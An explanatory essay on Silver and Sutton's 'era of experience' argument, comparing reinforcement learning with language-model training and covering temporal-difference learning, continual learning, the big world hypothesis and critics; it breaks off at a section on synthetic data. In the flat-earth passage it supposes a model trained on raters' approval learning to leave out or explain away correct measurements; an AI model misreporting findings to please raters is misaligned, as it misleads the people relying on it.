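# The era-of-experience argument: must general AI learn from ongoing interaction, and what would that mean for safety?

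## How do reinforcement learning and language-model training differ?

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) argue that AI trained on human data (text, demonstrations and ratings that people produce) is nearing its limits. They expect superhuman systems to learn mostly from experience, meaning data that an agent produces by acting in an environment and observing the results. Both specialize in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies learning by trial and error. Silver led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award, invented several of the field's main methods and co-wrote its standard textbook.

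"Welcome to the Era of Experience" contrasts its proposal with large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which companies train before release. The disagreement concerns safety as well as capability, because a system that keeps learning after release may come to behave differently from the version its developers tested. The two sides also use some words, especially "learning", to mean different things, so it helps to start with how each training method works.

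### The agent and its environment

Reinforcement learning splits the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent receives an observation of the environment, usually incomplete, and a reward, which is a single number. It responds with an action, which affects the environment, and then receives the next observation and reward. *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022) defines experience as only these three ongoing series of observations, actions and rewards.

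The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible over time. Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, the textbook, write the quantity to maximise as a sum:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after, and γ (gamma) is a discount rate between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as about 0.39. Discounting can also keep the total finite for an agent that never stops. A reward of 1 on every step forever adds up to 10 if γ = 0.9, but to infinity if γ = 1.

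In supervised learning, the most common kind of machine learning, each training example has a label that gives the correct output, and the system adjusts itself to reduce the gap between its output and the label. A reinforcement-learning agent never receives the right answer, only a reward. Andrew Barto, Sutton's doctoral supervisor, explains in *Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that a reward is an evaluation, and whoever gives it need not know what the best action would have been. He compares this to a film critic, who can pan a film without being able to describe a better one. The agent therefore has to find good actions by trying them, and it must sometimes pass up the best action found so far to test another. Researchers call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation, and supervised learning in its pure form doesn't face it. Sutton goes further in his lecture slides, *The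 Increasing Role of Sensorimotor Experience in AI*, saying that supervised learning involves no experience, only special training data.

### Four components

In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) proposes that an agent has four internal components, each of which he finds under other names in psychology, economics, control theory and neuroscience.

Perception turns the history of observations and actions into a compact summary of the present situation, called the state. For example, a skilled chess player looks at a board and sees threats and pawn structure, while a beginner sees only individual pieces. The policy maps a state to an action, and it has to be fast. The value function maps a state to a number, the total future reward to expect from that state. Sutton likens this to an intuition, because the number comes quickly and without reasons,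 though it may be based on long experience.

The last component predicts what state will follow if the agent takes a given action. Most people call it a world model, but Sutton prefers "transition model" because he thinks much of what people would call a model of the world is already in perception. In chess, the rules provide this component, but elsewhere the agent generally has to learn it. An agent with both a world model and a value function can plan by simulating an action, checking the value of the predicted result, and adjusting its policy accordingly, all without taking the action.

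In the Alberta Plan, all four components keep learning, and planning runs in the background while the other three run at every step. The plan is more a design for an agent than a description of an existing one. Sutton and colleagues say that perception is perhaps the least understood component, and that nobody yet knows how to make planning both effective and general.

### How a distant goal reinforces an early move

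When an agent wins a game after forty good moves, it is hard to tell which of them deserve the credit. Researchers call this the credit-assignment problem, and it gets worse the further away the reward is. Sutton and Barto warn against addressing it by rewarding intermediate successes, such as capturing pieces, because the agent might then find ways to capture pieces at the cost of losing the game.

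Sutton's own solution, from the 1980s, is temporal-difference learning. Its simplest form is one line:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

V(s) is the agent's current estimate of the value of the state it has just left, s′ is the state it has just reached, and r is the reward it received in between. The step size α sets how far to move the estimate. The quantity in square brackets, the temporal-difference error, measures how much better or worse the agent's prospects look after the step than before it.

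Chess makes a convenient example. Score a win as 1 and anything else as 0, and set γ to 1, so that the value of a position is simply the estimated chance of winning from it. The agent is in a level position with V(s) = 0.5. It wins a bishop, and the new position has V(s′) = 0.7. The game is not over, so r = 0. With α = 0.1 the update gives:

0.5 + 0.1 × [0 + 0.7 − 0.5] = 0.52

The agent now rates the old position slightly higher, and it learned this mid-game, before anyone had won. It can also use the same error of 0.2 to adjust its policy. Sutton explained in *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that taking the piece raises the prediction of winning, and that this rise immediately reinforces the move that led to the capture. The capture raises the prediction only because positions like the new one tended to end in wins in earlier games; it earns no reward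 itself.

Credit then passes back to earlier positions. Say the position one move earlier also has a value of 0.5. The next time the agent passes through both positions, with no reward in between, the earlier position's value moves a tenth of the way towards 0.52 and becomes 0.502. The change is tiny, but over a great many games even the value of an opening move comes to carry some information about how games finish.

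Sutton told Patel that the same mechanism covers a person who spends ten years building a company. Each sign of progress, he said, raises the forecast and rewards the steps that produced it. This is a stretch, because a chess program can play its game many times, while a founder may start only one or two companies. The founder's value function therefore has to draw on other experience. When Patel objected that reward provides little information for so much learning, Sutton replied that the agent also learns from everything it observes, mainly by building its transition model.

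Another reason temporal-difference learning matters for agents that never stop is that it can learn before the final outcome is known. The older alternative, which Sutton and Barto call Monte Carlo learning, waits for that outcome and then corrects every estimate together. They give the example of a driver who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute trip home and after 25 minutes is stuck in a traffic jam, with perhaps another 25 to go. A Monte Carlo learner cannot revise the original estimate until the driver gets home, while a temporal-difference learner immediately moves it towards 50. The delay hardly matters for a single commute, but some tasks never end, and a Monte Carlo learner would learn nothing from them.

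### How a language model is made

Language-model training starts from a different kind of data than reinforcement learning does. Andrej Karpathy's *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) lists the training stages that AI companies had settled on by the start of 2025 and the one they added that year.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training a language model. The model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers feed it human text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. For example, if the text reads "The capital of France is Paris" and the network gave "Paris" a probability of 0.6, the training program records a loss of −ln 0.6, about 0.51, and changes all the weights a little so that the loss would be smaller next time. Repeating this over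 trillions of tokens produces a system that can continue almost any text plausibly. Pretraining is close to supervised learning, with the text itself as the label. The network's predictions don't affect the training text that comes next, which is the same whether they were good or bad.

To turn a network that continues text into an assistant, developers train it first on example answers that people have written, and then on human ratings, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the developers tune the language model towards answers that this second network scores highly. The answer is the action and the score is the reward, but the score reflects what a rater thought of the answer, not what happened to somebody who followed it. PPO, the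 algorithm that Raschka lists for this stage in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, normally also trains a value function, which estimates future reward only up to the end of the current answer. Silver and Sutton's claim that this technique avoided the need for value functions by replacing them with human judgement is therefore a little loose.

In 2025, developers added the next stage on a large scale. Karpathy calls it reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards; a more general name is reinforcement fine-tuning. Developers give the model many separate tasks that a computer can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model attempts each task several times without being shown how to solve it. A checker marks the attempts, and the training algorithm makes the successful kinds more likely, often by scoring each attempt against the others in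 its group. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes, Karpathy says that models trained this way begin to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back over their own work, in ways that look to people like reasoning. He adds that the new stage took up much of the computing power that companies had meant for pretraining. Raschka still calls pretraining the required foundation for everything that follows.

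Reinforcement fine-tuning is reinforcement learning by the textbook's definition, because the model learns by trial and error from a reward that does not contain the answer. Language-model developers therefore use reinforcement learning too. A current language model differs from the agent in Sutton's four-part design mostly in when it learns. Developers release the model after the last training stage, and its weights normally stay frozen from then on.

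### Weights and context

A chatbot can use what it is told during a conversation without any change to its weights, which are the same for every user of that model. If a user mentions that a client hates phone calls, the chatbot will suggest an email. It can do this because the remark is in its context window, the limited stretch of text that the model processes each time it produces a token. This text includes the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or search results. When the conversation ends, the fact about the client is lost unless the surrounding software saves a note and pastes it into the next conversation, as many products now do under the name "memory".

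Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's who has founded a company with him, says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* that adding context changes a model's state, but the model itself does not learn. It responds to the new state in ways it has already learned. Javed does count one current practice as continual learning. Cursor, a coding-tool company, collects data from many users and periodically updates the weights of some of its models. He considers this inefficient because one person cannot teach their own copy something that the other users do not want.

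Sutton has not been entirely consistent about whether adaptation in context counts as learning from experience. In a footnote to their paper, he and Silver allow a reinforcement-learning algorithm to adapt "by any means", and give both weight updates and in-context adaptation as examples. He is stricter in interviews. He told Patel that in a continual-learning system the knowledge gained on the job just goes into the weights, and when a Sequoia Capital interviewer brought up chatbots' memories and in-context learning, he answered that their weights never change. A frozen model that corrects itself halfway through a task is therefore adapting from experience by the looser standard, but not learning at all by the stricter one.

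### An assistant's first and hundredth week

In her first week, a new office assistant books the director a 7 a.m. flight and finds out that he never flies before nine. By her hundredth week she knows that, as well as which supplier's invoices need checking and which meetings can be postponed. Some of what she did in week ten, such as setting up a new filing system, only started to help in week sixty.

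Her working life is a stream, an unbroken sequence of observations, actions and rewards. An episode is a short, self-contained run of interaction, after which the environment resets to a starting position regardless of how the run ended. A game of chess is an episode, and so is one maths problem in reinforcement fine-tuning.

A frozen language model that treats each request as an episode would have the same weights in week one hundred of the job as in week one. It might do the job better by then, but only because its software had saved notes and put them back into the context window. It also could not, within a single request, aim for a result that would appear fifty weeks later.

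In continual learning, an agent never stops learning from new experience and doesn't lose what it already knew. If the office switches to new accounting software in week sixty, an assistant that can't adjust fails this definition. So does one that masters the software but loses the ability to book flights.

Streams and continual learning usually appear together, but either can occur without the other. A chess program learns from one game to the next, even though the board resets every time, because its value function carries over. A frozen model with a large enough file of notes could work for a hundred weeks without a reset and never change a weight. Sutton and colleagues want both, along with a rule they call temporal uniformity, under which there are no special training periods and any learning or planning the agent does happens on every time step. They allow that some situations may call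 for exceptions. An assistant built to this rule would have no training phase before the job began, and it would run the same learning algorithms in its hundredth week as on its first morning.

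## What do Silver and Sutton claim, and who agrees?

Silver and Sutton wrote "Welcome to the Era of Experience" as a chapter for a book, *Designing an Intelligence*. It runs to about eight pages and contains no new experiments. The argument comes in pieces under several headings, but it rests on four premises:

1. Useful human data is running out. In mathematics, coding and science, AI developers have used up most of the human data that could still improve a strong system, or soon will.
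2. Imitation cannot exceed its source. Copying people can make a system competent at a great many things, but probably not better than people at many of the important ones.
3. New knowledge has to pass a test against the world. A system that only reworks what people already believe will keep their mistakes.
4. Data from interaction improves as the agent does. A stronger agent reaches new situations and learns from them, while it soon outgrows any fixed method of generating practice data.

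They conclude that data from experience will eventually dwarf the human data in today's systems.

The premise about data running out has the least support in the paper. Silver and Sutton call the slowdown in progress demonstrable, but they give no figures and cite nobody. They also mean only progress from supervised learning on human data. AI companies were already adding reinforcement fine-tuning when the paper came out, so human data could run short without slowing the progress of language models.

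The premise about imitation needs a qualification, because an imitator may outperform the people it copies. A program that always played the move most of a thousand club chess players would choose might well beat them all, since they blunder in different places and the majority's move is often better than any one player's. But it would not find a move that nearly all of them would reject. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, found many such moves. Sutton, a chess player, told Patel how impressed he was that it would give up pieces for a better position and then wait patiently for the benefit. The same limit applies to learning from human ratings, because an agent that needs an expert's approval cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates.

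Silver and Sutton's main example of data that improves as the agent does is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that reached silver-medal standard on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

AlphaProof shows that a system can learn far beyond its human data, but it is weaker evidence about learning from the world. A proof checker applies known rules and gives quick feedback as often as needed. Sutton told Patel that mathematics is more like standard planning, whereas an agent has to learn what its actions lead to in the empirical world. In a 2026 interview with Javed, Sequoia's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton said that the field had no example of a system that learns a model and then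 plans with it. Javed immediately narrowed the claim to models built on abstractions that the system discovers for itself. Sutton's original claim is too strong, because MuZero, another DeepMind program that Silver worked on, learned a model of each game it played and planned with it.

Physics offers at least one possible test outside mathematics. At a panel discussion that Physics World covered, the particle physicist Thea Klaeboe Åarrestad outlined a possible use of experiential learning at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Operators there have to control the magnets that keep protons on course, so a learner's bad guesses would have real consequences.

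### Four features of an experiential agent

Silver and Sutton expect agents in the new era to differ from chatbots in four ways, which they illustrate with three imaginary assistants, for health, education and science.

*Streams.* The health agent connects to a user's wearable devices, follows sleep, activity and diet for many months, and adjusts its advice to the trends. The education agent follows a user's progress in a new language, perhaps for years. The science agent pursues a goal such as finding a new material or reducing carbon dioxide by making long-term observations, running simulations and suggesting real experiments. In each case, a step may be worth taking even if it brings no immediate benefit or does some harm, such as a hard week of exercise that leaves the user tired.

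*Grounded actions and observations.* A chatbot exchanges text with a person. Animals instead interact with one another through the same senses and muscles they use for everything else. Silver and Sutton see a move away from text exchange in coding agents that run a program and observe the result, and in agents that operate a computer through its ordinary screen interface. Their science agent would go further and read environmental sensors, operate a telescope or move a robotic arm in a laboratory.

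*Grounded rewards* come from the consequences of an agent's actions, not from a rater's advance opinion of them. A health agent's reward might combine resting heart rate, hours of sleep and activity levels. An education agent might be rewarded for exam results, and a science agent for measured carbon dioxide or the tensile strength of a simulated material. People can supply grounded rewards too, for example by eating a cake and reporting that it was tasty, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is prejudging it. Silver and Sutton would let users' feedback adjust which signals count, so that an agent helping with Spanish is rewarded for Spanish exam results and not for steps walked.

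*Planning and reasoning in non-human terms.* Language models reason by writing intermediate steps in text before they answer. Silver and Sutton doubt that human language is the most efficient medium for reasoning, and they expect agents to learn others, which might be symbolic or use continuous numbers. They also want agents to plan using a world model. Before suggesting a local gym or a health podcast, for instance, the health agent would predict how each would change the user's heart rate and sleep, and what the user might say next. It would correct the model when its predictions turned out wrong. In their scheme, language models could still choose actions or evaluate the predicted results.

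Developers can build some of these features without the others. AlphaProof's reward depended on a real result, but it had no lifelong stream. A coding agent that runs its own programs acts on a real computer and sees what happens, but its weights may stay frozen. Success with one feature is therefore limited evidence for the full set, and streams are the least tested feature in current systems.

### Simulation, human data, experience

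The paper also divides the history of AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, reinforcement-learning programs matched or beat people at backgammon, Go, Atari games and StarCraft II, mostly inside simulators with a clear reward. Silver and Sutton admit that these agents never moved from closed problems to the open-ended real world, where many rewards are possible and none is precisely defined.

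The programs were also narrow. Patel relayed the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero was a general recipe for training specialists, because each game needed a separately trained system. Sutton answered that MuZero's designers had never aimed for a single agent. He would treat chess and Atari as different situations in the one world a person lives in.

The era of human data brought the breadth that had been missing. Silver and Sutton say the field gave up an agent's ability to discover knowledge for itself in exchange, and they expect the era of experience to combine the two. Their chart of the eras, which shows how much of the field's effort and computation goes to reinforcement learning, is only a sketch. In it they predict the return of reinforcement learning, the method on which both of them built their careers.

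Silver and Sutton draw much of their evidence that the new era is close from language-model companies. They cite computer-using agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with reinforcement learning. So the change they described in April 2025 was happening partly within the human-data approach.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

Sutton had already made the historical part of the argument in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He looked back over 70 years of AI research and found the same pattern several times. Researchers build their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helps at first and is satisfying. Then progress levels off, and eventually a rival approach wins by putting much more computation into search and learning.

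Sutton's explanation is that computation keeps getting cheaper. Over the few years of a typical research project, the available computing power looks fixed, so adding human knowledge seems to be one of the only ways to improve. Over a slightly longer period, general methods can use vastly more computation. Sutton's examples include the chess computer that used massive search to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program an understanding of chess. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. He concluded that researchers should build in only the methods for discovering things, not what people have already discovered.

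Language models only partly fit the lesson. They use enormous amounts of computation to learn from much of the internet, which fits, but what they learn from is human knowledge. Sutton told Sequoia that they are both a positive and a negative example. He had told Patel that he expects systems that learn from experience to overtake them, which would make language models another instance of the pattern. This hasn't happened yet, so it is a prediction from the lesson and not evidence for it. He also told Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about a 70-year period and need not hold for the next 70 years.

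Sutton's objection has also broadened a little. In 2019, he warned mainly against knowledge that researchers design into a system, and he counted deep learning on huge training sets of human speech, usually with human transcripts, as progress in speech recognition. By 2025, he objected to human data too. The examples in his 2019 essay are much better evidence against hand-built knowledge than against learning from what people have said and written.

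The roboticist Rodney Brooks published an objection, *A Better Lesson*, within about a week. He argued that the successful methods still relied on human ingenuity, but in different places. In image recognition, people choose the training method, label the images, and design the network so that it can recognise an object anywhere in a picture. Making the network learn that ability from scratch would require vastly more computation. Brooks wanted researchers to count the total cost of a solution, including electricity. He estimated that the computers in a self-driving car use about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain.

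This disagreement is partly about degree, because Sutton accepts in his essay the same image-recognition design as one of the few assumptions that modern networks keep. But Brooks's accounting also applies to experiential agents, because somebody has to choose the reward signals and, if the agent practises in a simulator, build the simulator. Javed now makes a similar complaint about synthetic data (training data that a program generates). He asked Sequoia's interviewers who would generate it if the engineers at the big AI labs all went on vacation. He and Sutton have also adopted Brooks's figure of 20 watts as a target for running a trillion-parameter model, though Javed concedes that present memory technology makes this impossible.

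### "Reward is enough"

Sutton and Silver had also made a more theoretical argument together in *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as a means of maximising reward in an environment. Its examples are a squirrel that maximises the food it eats and a kitchen robot that maximises cleanliness. Even with that single goal, a squirrel in a complicated world needs perception to find nuts, memory to recover the ones it buried, and some social skill to keep other squirrels away from them. If the proposal is right, a simple reward, a rich environment and a powerful enough learner could produce all these abilities, and engineers might not need a separate theory of each.

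Peter Vamplew and colleagues wrote the main published reply, *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021). They object that intelligence involves weighing conflicting objectives, which a scalar reward (a single number) represents poorly. Silver and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives and different attitudes to risk.

A small example shows what is at stake. Say a health agent can choose between three plans and scores each for fitness and comfort. Plan A scores 10 and 0, plan B scores 0 and 10, and plan C is a compromise with 4 and 4. The designer gives fitness a weight of w and comfort a weight of 1 − w:

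A = 10w  B = 10(1 − w)  C = 4

Whatever w is, either A or B scores at least 5, so the agent will never choose C, the compromise, though many users would. The designer can fix this with a different formula, such as taking the smaller of the two scores, which gives C a 4 and the others 0. The reward is still one number, so the example doesn't refute the hypothesis. But somebody has to pick the right formula before the agent starts learning, and users may not know what they prefer until they have seen the options.

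In *Scalar Reward is Not Enough* (2023), a three-page conference version of their argument, the critics add that even if a single-number reward were enough to create general AI, using one would make bad outcomes much more likely. By 2025, Silver and Sutton had partly accepted the practical problem, writing that one fixed signal does not look sufficient for an AI that users can steer. They proposed a reward function that changes with the user's goal but still outputs a single number.

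"Reward is enough" gives little reason to abandon language models. Silver and Sutton note that the environment may include people and that the reward may come from human feedback. The hypothesis also does not specify how much experience an agent would need, and a method that works in principle could still be too slow to be practical if the agent starts from scratch.

### Three versions of the claim

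Sutton has taken different positions on language models at different times, and Silver seems to have moved as well.

Silver and Sutton make the mildest version of their claim in the April 2025 paper, where they write that the transition may already have started with language models and that today's technology, with the right algorithms, is a strong enough foundation. Their footnote counts adaptation in context, so even a frozen model could qualify while it works on a task. Many people who build language models could accept all of this. Patel told Sutton that these builders also expect most future computation to go into learning from experience, with a language model as the base.

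Sutton rejected that base in September 2025, telling Patel that language models start in exactly the wrong place, mainly because he thinks they lack a goal. When Patel pressed him on why researchers couldn't add experience to a language model later, Sutton conceded that it was possible in principle, but said that in practice researchers get locked into the human-knowledge approach and lose to methods that scale.

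Silver, meanwhile, was leaving Google DeepMind. Fortune (2026) reported in January that he had founded a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Its investors Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* of a "superlearner" that will discover all knowledge through its own experience, without human data: "No pre-training. No imitation." That is an investor's announcement, not a technical plan, but Silver told Will Knight, in WIRED's *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path* (2026), that he wanted a lab devoted entirely to this approach. The company had by then raised $1.1 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reported in September that it had recruited further senior people, some from DeepMind.

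Sutton took a position somewhere in between in his 2026 interview. He called language models an amazing scientific breakthrough and put the fluent use of language at "20 percent or a quarter of intelligence". That was more a figure of speech than a measurement, but it was a large concession, because he had told Patel that language was a small veneer on the surface. Javed went further and said that developers could do as much pretraining as they liked, as long as the model kept learning afterwards. But he doesn't think they can simply add this ability to an existing model. His proposed algorithms have to learn how to learn while they acquire knowledge, so developers would need to train a new foundation model from scratch.

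The four premises best support the mild version. If human data is limited and new knowledge needs testing, then AI will need experience at some point, but that doesn't mean it should begin without human data. AlphaProof, the paper's main example, began with a hundred thousand human proofs. The argument for "no pre-training" also has to assume that starting with human data does lasting damage. The support for that assumption is mostly the history in "The Bitter Lesson" and AlphaZero, which outplayed its predecessor without learning from human games.

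Silver and Sutton also appear to disagree about where experience should come from. Silver told WIRED that he plans to put agents inside simulations, where they can pursue goals and learn to work together. Sutton told Sequoia that any simulation is microscopic compared with the real world. He was talking about synthetic data and self-driving cars, but the objection also applies to Silver's plan. Javed approves of simulators only if the agent builds them from its own experience and can correct them.

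### The flat-earth thought experiment

Silver told WIRED that language models will not be enough. A model sent back to a time when everyone believed the Earth was flat would go on believing this if it could not interact with the real world, he said, even if it kept improving its own code. The 2025 paper has a longer version, in which an AI trained on the thinking of 5,000 years ago explains physical events by spirits, and one trained on the thinking of 300 years ago uses Newton's mechanics.

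The argument works for a model that is cut off from the world, because better code can't supply a measurement that nobody has made. It is less clear whether the argument works for a model that can use tools, as many now can.

Suppose the flat-earth model can get shadow measurements from people in distant cities. At noon the sun is directly overhead in one city and 7.2 degrees from the vertical in another, 800 kilometres to the north. On a round Earth, 7.2 degrees is a fiftieth of a circle, which gives a circumference of 40,000 kilometres. But a flat Earth with a small sun about 6,300 kilometres up would produce the same shadows. The model needs a measurement from a third city, say 4,000 kilometres north of the first. The sun there would be 36 degrees from the vertical on a round Earth and about 32 degrees on a flat one, so a careful measurement can show which is right.

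This procedure doesn't require the model's weights to change. The model needs geometry, which it could have learned from human texts, and it has to generate the rival explanation and request the extra measurement. We don't know whether a model trained only on flat-earth writing would do this, but people who grew up with the beliefs of their time did.

When the task ends, the frozen model will still go back to saying the Earth is flat unless its software saves the result or its developers train the next version on it. The reward is also a problem. If flat-earthers rate the model's answers during training, they will mark down the correct one, and the model will learn to leave out its measurements or explain them away. A grounded reward, such as one for correctly predicting the next shadow, would avoid this. The thought experiment is therefore a good argument for using observations and rewards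 that depend on them, but a weak one against starting with human text.

### What other critics think is missing

Several prominent researchers and commentators share the view that language models lack something important, but they disagree about what it is.

Patel thinks that people become useful at work by learning on the job how the company runs and what each client wants, and that language models can't do this properly however large they get. Sutton agrees, and explains it by the big world hypothesis, the idea that nobody can teach an agent in advance about the particular part of the world where it will end up. They disagree about the remedy, since Patel would give a language model the ability to learn on the job and Sutton would start again.

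Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has argued for years that a system should learn a model of the world largely by watching it, for example on video, and then use that model to plan. Sutton also wants agents to plan with a learned model, but he gives reward a central place, while LeCun has compared reinforcement learning to the cherry on a cake that consists mostly of learning without rewards.

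At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Sutton called it extremely narrow to think of world models as low-level physics simulators, as Hu Hanyan reported in *Turing Award Winner Richard Sutton* (2026, in Chinese). He thinks a proper model should be able to answer questions such as "If I take this job, will I be happy?" This is a fair criticism of systems that generate the next frame of a video. It is weaker against LeCun, who also rejects predicting every pixel and wants models that predict at a more abstract level.

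Sutton proposes reaching that level with an architecture called OaK, short for "options and knowledge". The agent would set itself subproblems, learn a skill for solving each one, and then plan in large jumps from skill to skill. He acknowledged that nobody can build it yet, and Hu reports his estimate that artificial general intelligence may take another five, ten or even twenty years.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, emphasises generalisation. In late 2025, he told Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He compared them to a student who has practised competitive programming for 10,000 hours and wins contests, but is a worse programmer than a talented classmate who practised for 100. Like Silver, he has called human data a fossil fuel and expects a powerful AI to go on learning after its release.

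Sutton had made a similar point to Patel two months earlier. He said that nobody has good automated methods for making what a system learns in one situation carry over well to another. The standard training method, he argued, finds a solution to the training problems, but if several solutions exist, nothing in the method favours the one that generalises. When a network does generalise well, he thinks it is because researchers kept adjusting it until it did. Patel offered coding agents as a counterexample. There are many ways to write a working program, he said, and the models increasingly produce designs that experienced developers like. Sutton credited that to the people who train the models.

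If Sutton is right, switching to learning from experience will not solve the problem. Experiential agents use neural networks too, and an agent that meets something new every day depends even more on correctly applying what it has already learned. Sutton treats this as a gap in learning algorithms generally, so a stream of experience would not be enough without better algorithms.

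## Why would an agent need to keep learning all its life?

A program that has mastered noughts and crosses has nothing left to learn, so its developers can stop training it without losing anything. Sutton thinks an agent in the real world never reaches that point. His reason is the big world hypothesis, which he and Javed set out in a short workshop paper in 2024.

### A world with other agents in it

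The hypothesis is about how complex the world is relative to an agent. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that the world is massively more complex than any agent, and that this is obvious because the world contains many other agents. Javed added that neither of the two largest AI systems in existence could model the other, since they would be equally complex. A system with a trillion weights might need all of them to model another system of the same size, leaving none to model the weather or the wear in a robot's motors. Building a bigger system doesn't solve the problem, because someone could build a second one just as big.

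If the world is too big for the agent, the agent has no room to store the best possible policy or value function. The Alberta AI institute Amii (2023), summarising a talk by Javed, says this holds even with infinite data. So the agent has to approximate, and Sutton expects the approximations to be severe. A severe approximation can't be good everywhere, so the agent does best by fitting it to the part of the world it is in now and refitting it when it moves to another part.

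The argument is weakest in assuming that the agent needs all that detail. Nobody can predict everything another agent will do, but a driver mostly needs to predict that the oncoming car will stay on its own side. Go has more legal positions than the observable universe has atoms, yet a program that has stopped learning can still beat top professionals in ordinary play. But it can't repair its own weaknesses. In 2023 the amateur Kellin Pelrine beat the Go program KataGo in 14 of 15 games with a strategy that its training hadn't prepared it for. Researchers had found the strategy by training another program to attack KataGo. A big world therefore makes lifelong learning worthwhile only if the things that matter to the agent keep changing in ways its earlier training didn't cover.

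A good example of such a change, from Javed, is the loss of proprioception, the internal sense of where your limbs are. People who lose it can't walk at all at first, but over two or three years they learn to walk again by looking at their feet.

### A moving target

A toy problem illustrates the trade-off. At each step, an agent has to guess a number before seeing it. The number is +1 for 100 steps, then −1 for 100 steps, and so on forever. If the agent has to keep the same guess throughout, the best choice is 0, which is always off by 1, so the mean squared error is 1.

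Now take a learner that closes 10% of the gap between its guess and the number after every step. Just after a switch it is off by almost exactly 2, and each step multiplies the error by 0.9. The squared errors add up like this:

4 + 4(0.81) + 4(0.81)² + … ≈ 4 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 21

The learner's average error over 100 steps is about 0.21, roughly a fifth of the error of the best fixed guess. Researchers call this tracking, which means staying close to the current answer without ever finding a final one.

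The learner's advantage depends on how fast the world changes. If the number switches every ten steps, the learner spends most of its time catching up, and its error is about 1.02, slightly worse than always guessing 0. In a slow world, a frozen model also does well, as long as somebody replaces it now and then. Suppose the number switches every 100,000 steps and developers refit the frozen model every 1,000. After each switch, the frozen model has a squared error of 4 for at most 1,000 steps, so its average error is at most 0.04. The learner's error would be lower, about 0.0002, but for many jobs the difference wouldn't matter. If the number never changes but the observations are noisy, the learner does worse than a frozen average because it keeps adjusting to the noise.

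A frozen model can also beat the learner by reading the current state of the world from its input. Consider the rule "guess whatever the number was last time". It is wrong only at a switch, once every 100 steps, so its mean squared error is 4/100, or 0.04. That is well below the learner's error, although the rule never changes. A language model with recent events in its context window can do something similar, if it learned during training how to respond to such events and the relevant ones fit. The case for lifelong learning is stronger when a few recent observations aren't enough, as with someone who needs years of practice to walk by sight.

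### What counts as never stopping?

If the learner closes 100% of the gap at every step instead of 10%, it also just copies the last number. So the same behaviour can be described as either a frozen rule or very fast learning. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) deals with this by making the description part of the definition.

"A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning" starts with a set of behaviours called a basis, which might contain every possible fixed guess, or every setting of the weights in a particular neural network. It shows that any agent can be seen as switching among the members of some basis as its history grows. An agent's learning can stop once it settles on one member for good, so an agent that never settles is a continual learner. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it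 are continual learners.

The copying rule is a continual learner if the basis contains only fixed guesses, because it keeps switching between them forever. If the copying rule itself is added to the basis, the same agent has settled before its first step. Abel and colleagues prove that, apart from a special case, any continual problem stops being one under some other basis. They reply that engineers can't choose a basis freely, because their memory and computation are limited and they have to pick a particular network. That is reasonable, but it leaves room for argument about language models. A chatbot with frozen weights has stopped learning if the basis is the possible settings of those weights, but not if the basis is fixed replies that ignore the conversation. Sutton's looser and stricter standards for in-context adaptation differ in much the same way.

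Abel and colleagues also ran a small experiment in a grid world that switched at random among ten versions, on average once every 1,000 steps. A learner with a constant step size of 0.1 earned more reward than one whose step size shrank to zero, a conclusion they call unsurprising.

Many formal versions of the big world hypothesis limit the agent's memory or computing power, so a bigger computer might remove the need to keep learning. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) instead puts the agent inside its environment. One environment that fits the paper's definition is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules and can imitate any computer. An agent there would be a pattern of cells, and the grid around it would always be larger than the pattern.

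In their setting, an agent of any size that stops learning always falls short of the best possible result. But they give the agent an unusual goal, interactivity, which means behaviour that grows more complex while the agent can still predict it from past experience. In practice they measure how much continued learning reduces the agent's prediction errors compared with a version that has stopped learning, so an agent that stops is bound to do badly. An agent that only has to keep a room at 20 degrees lives in the same big world but may have little reason to go on learning.

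### The argument about synthetic data

Developers could try to prepare an agent for situations they didn't foresee by generating a great many situations in advance. Sonya Huang, one of Sequoia Capital's interviewers, pressed Sutton and Javed on this, saying that the real world is finite but developers can have infinite synthetic worlds.

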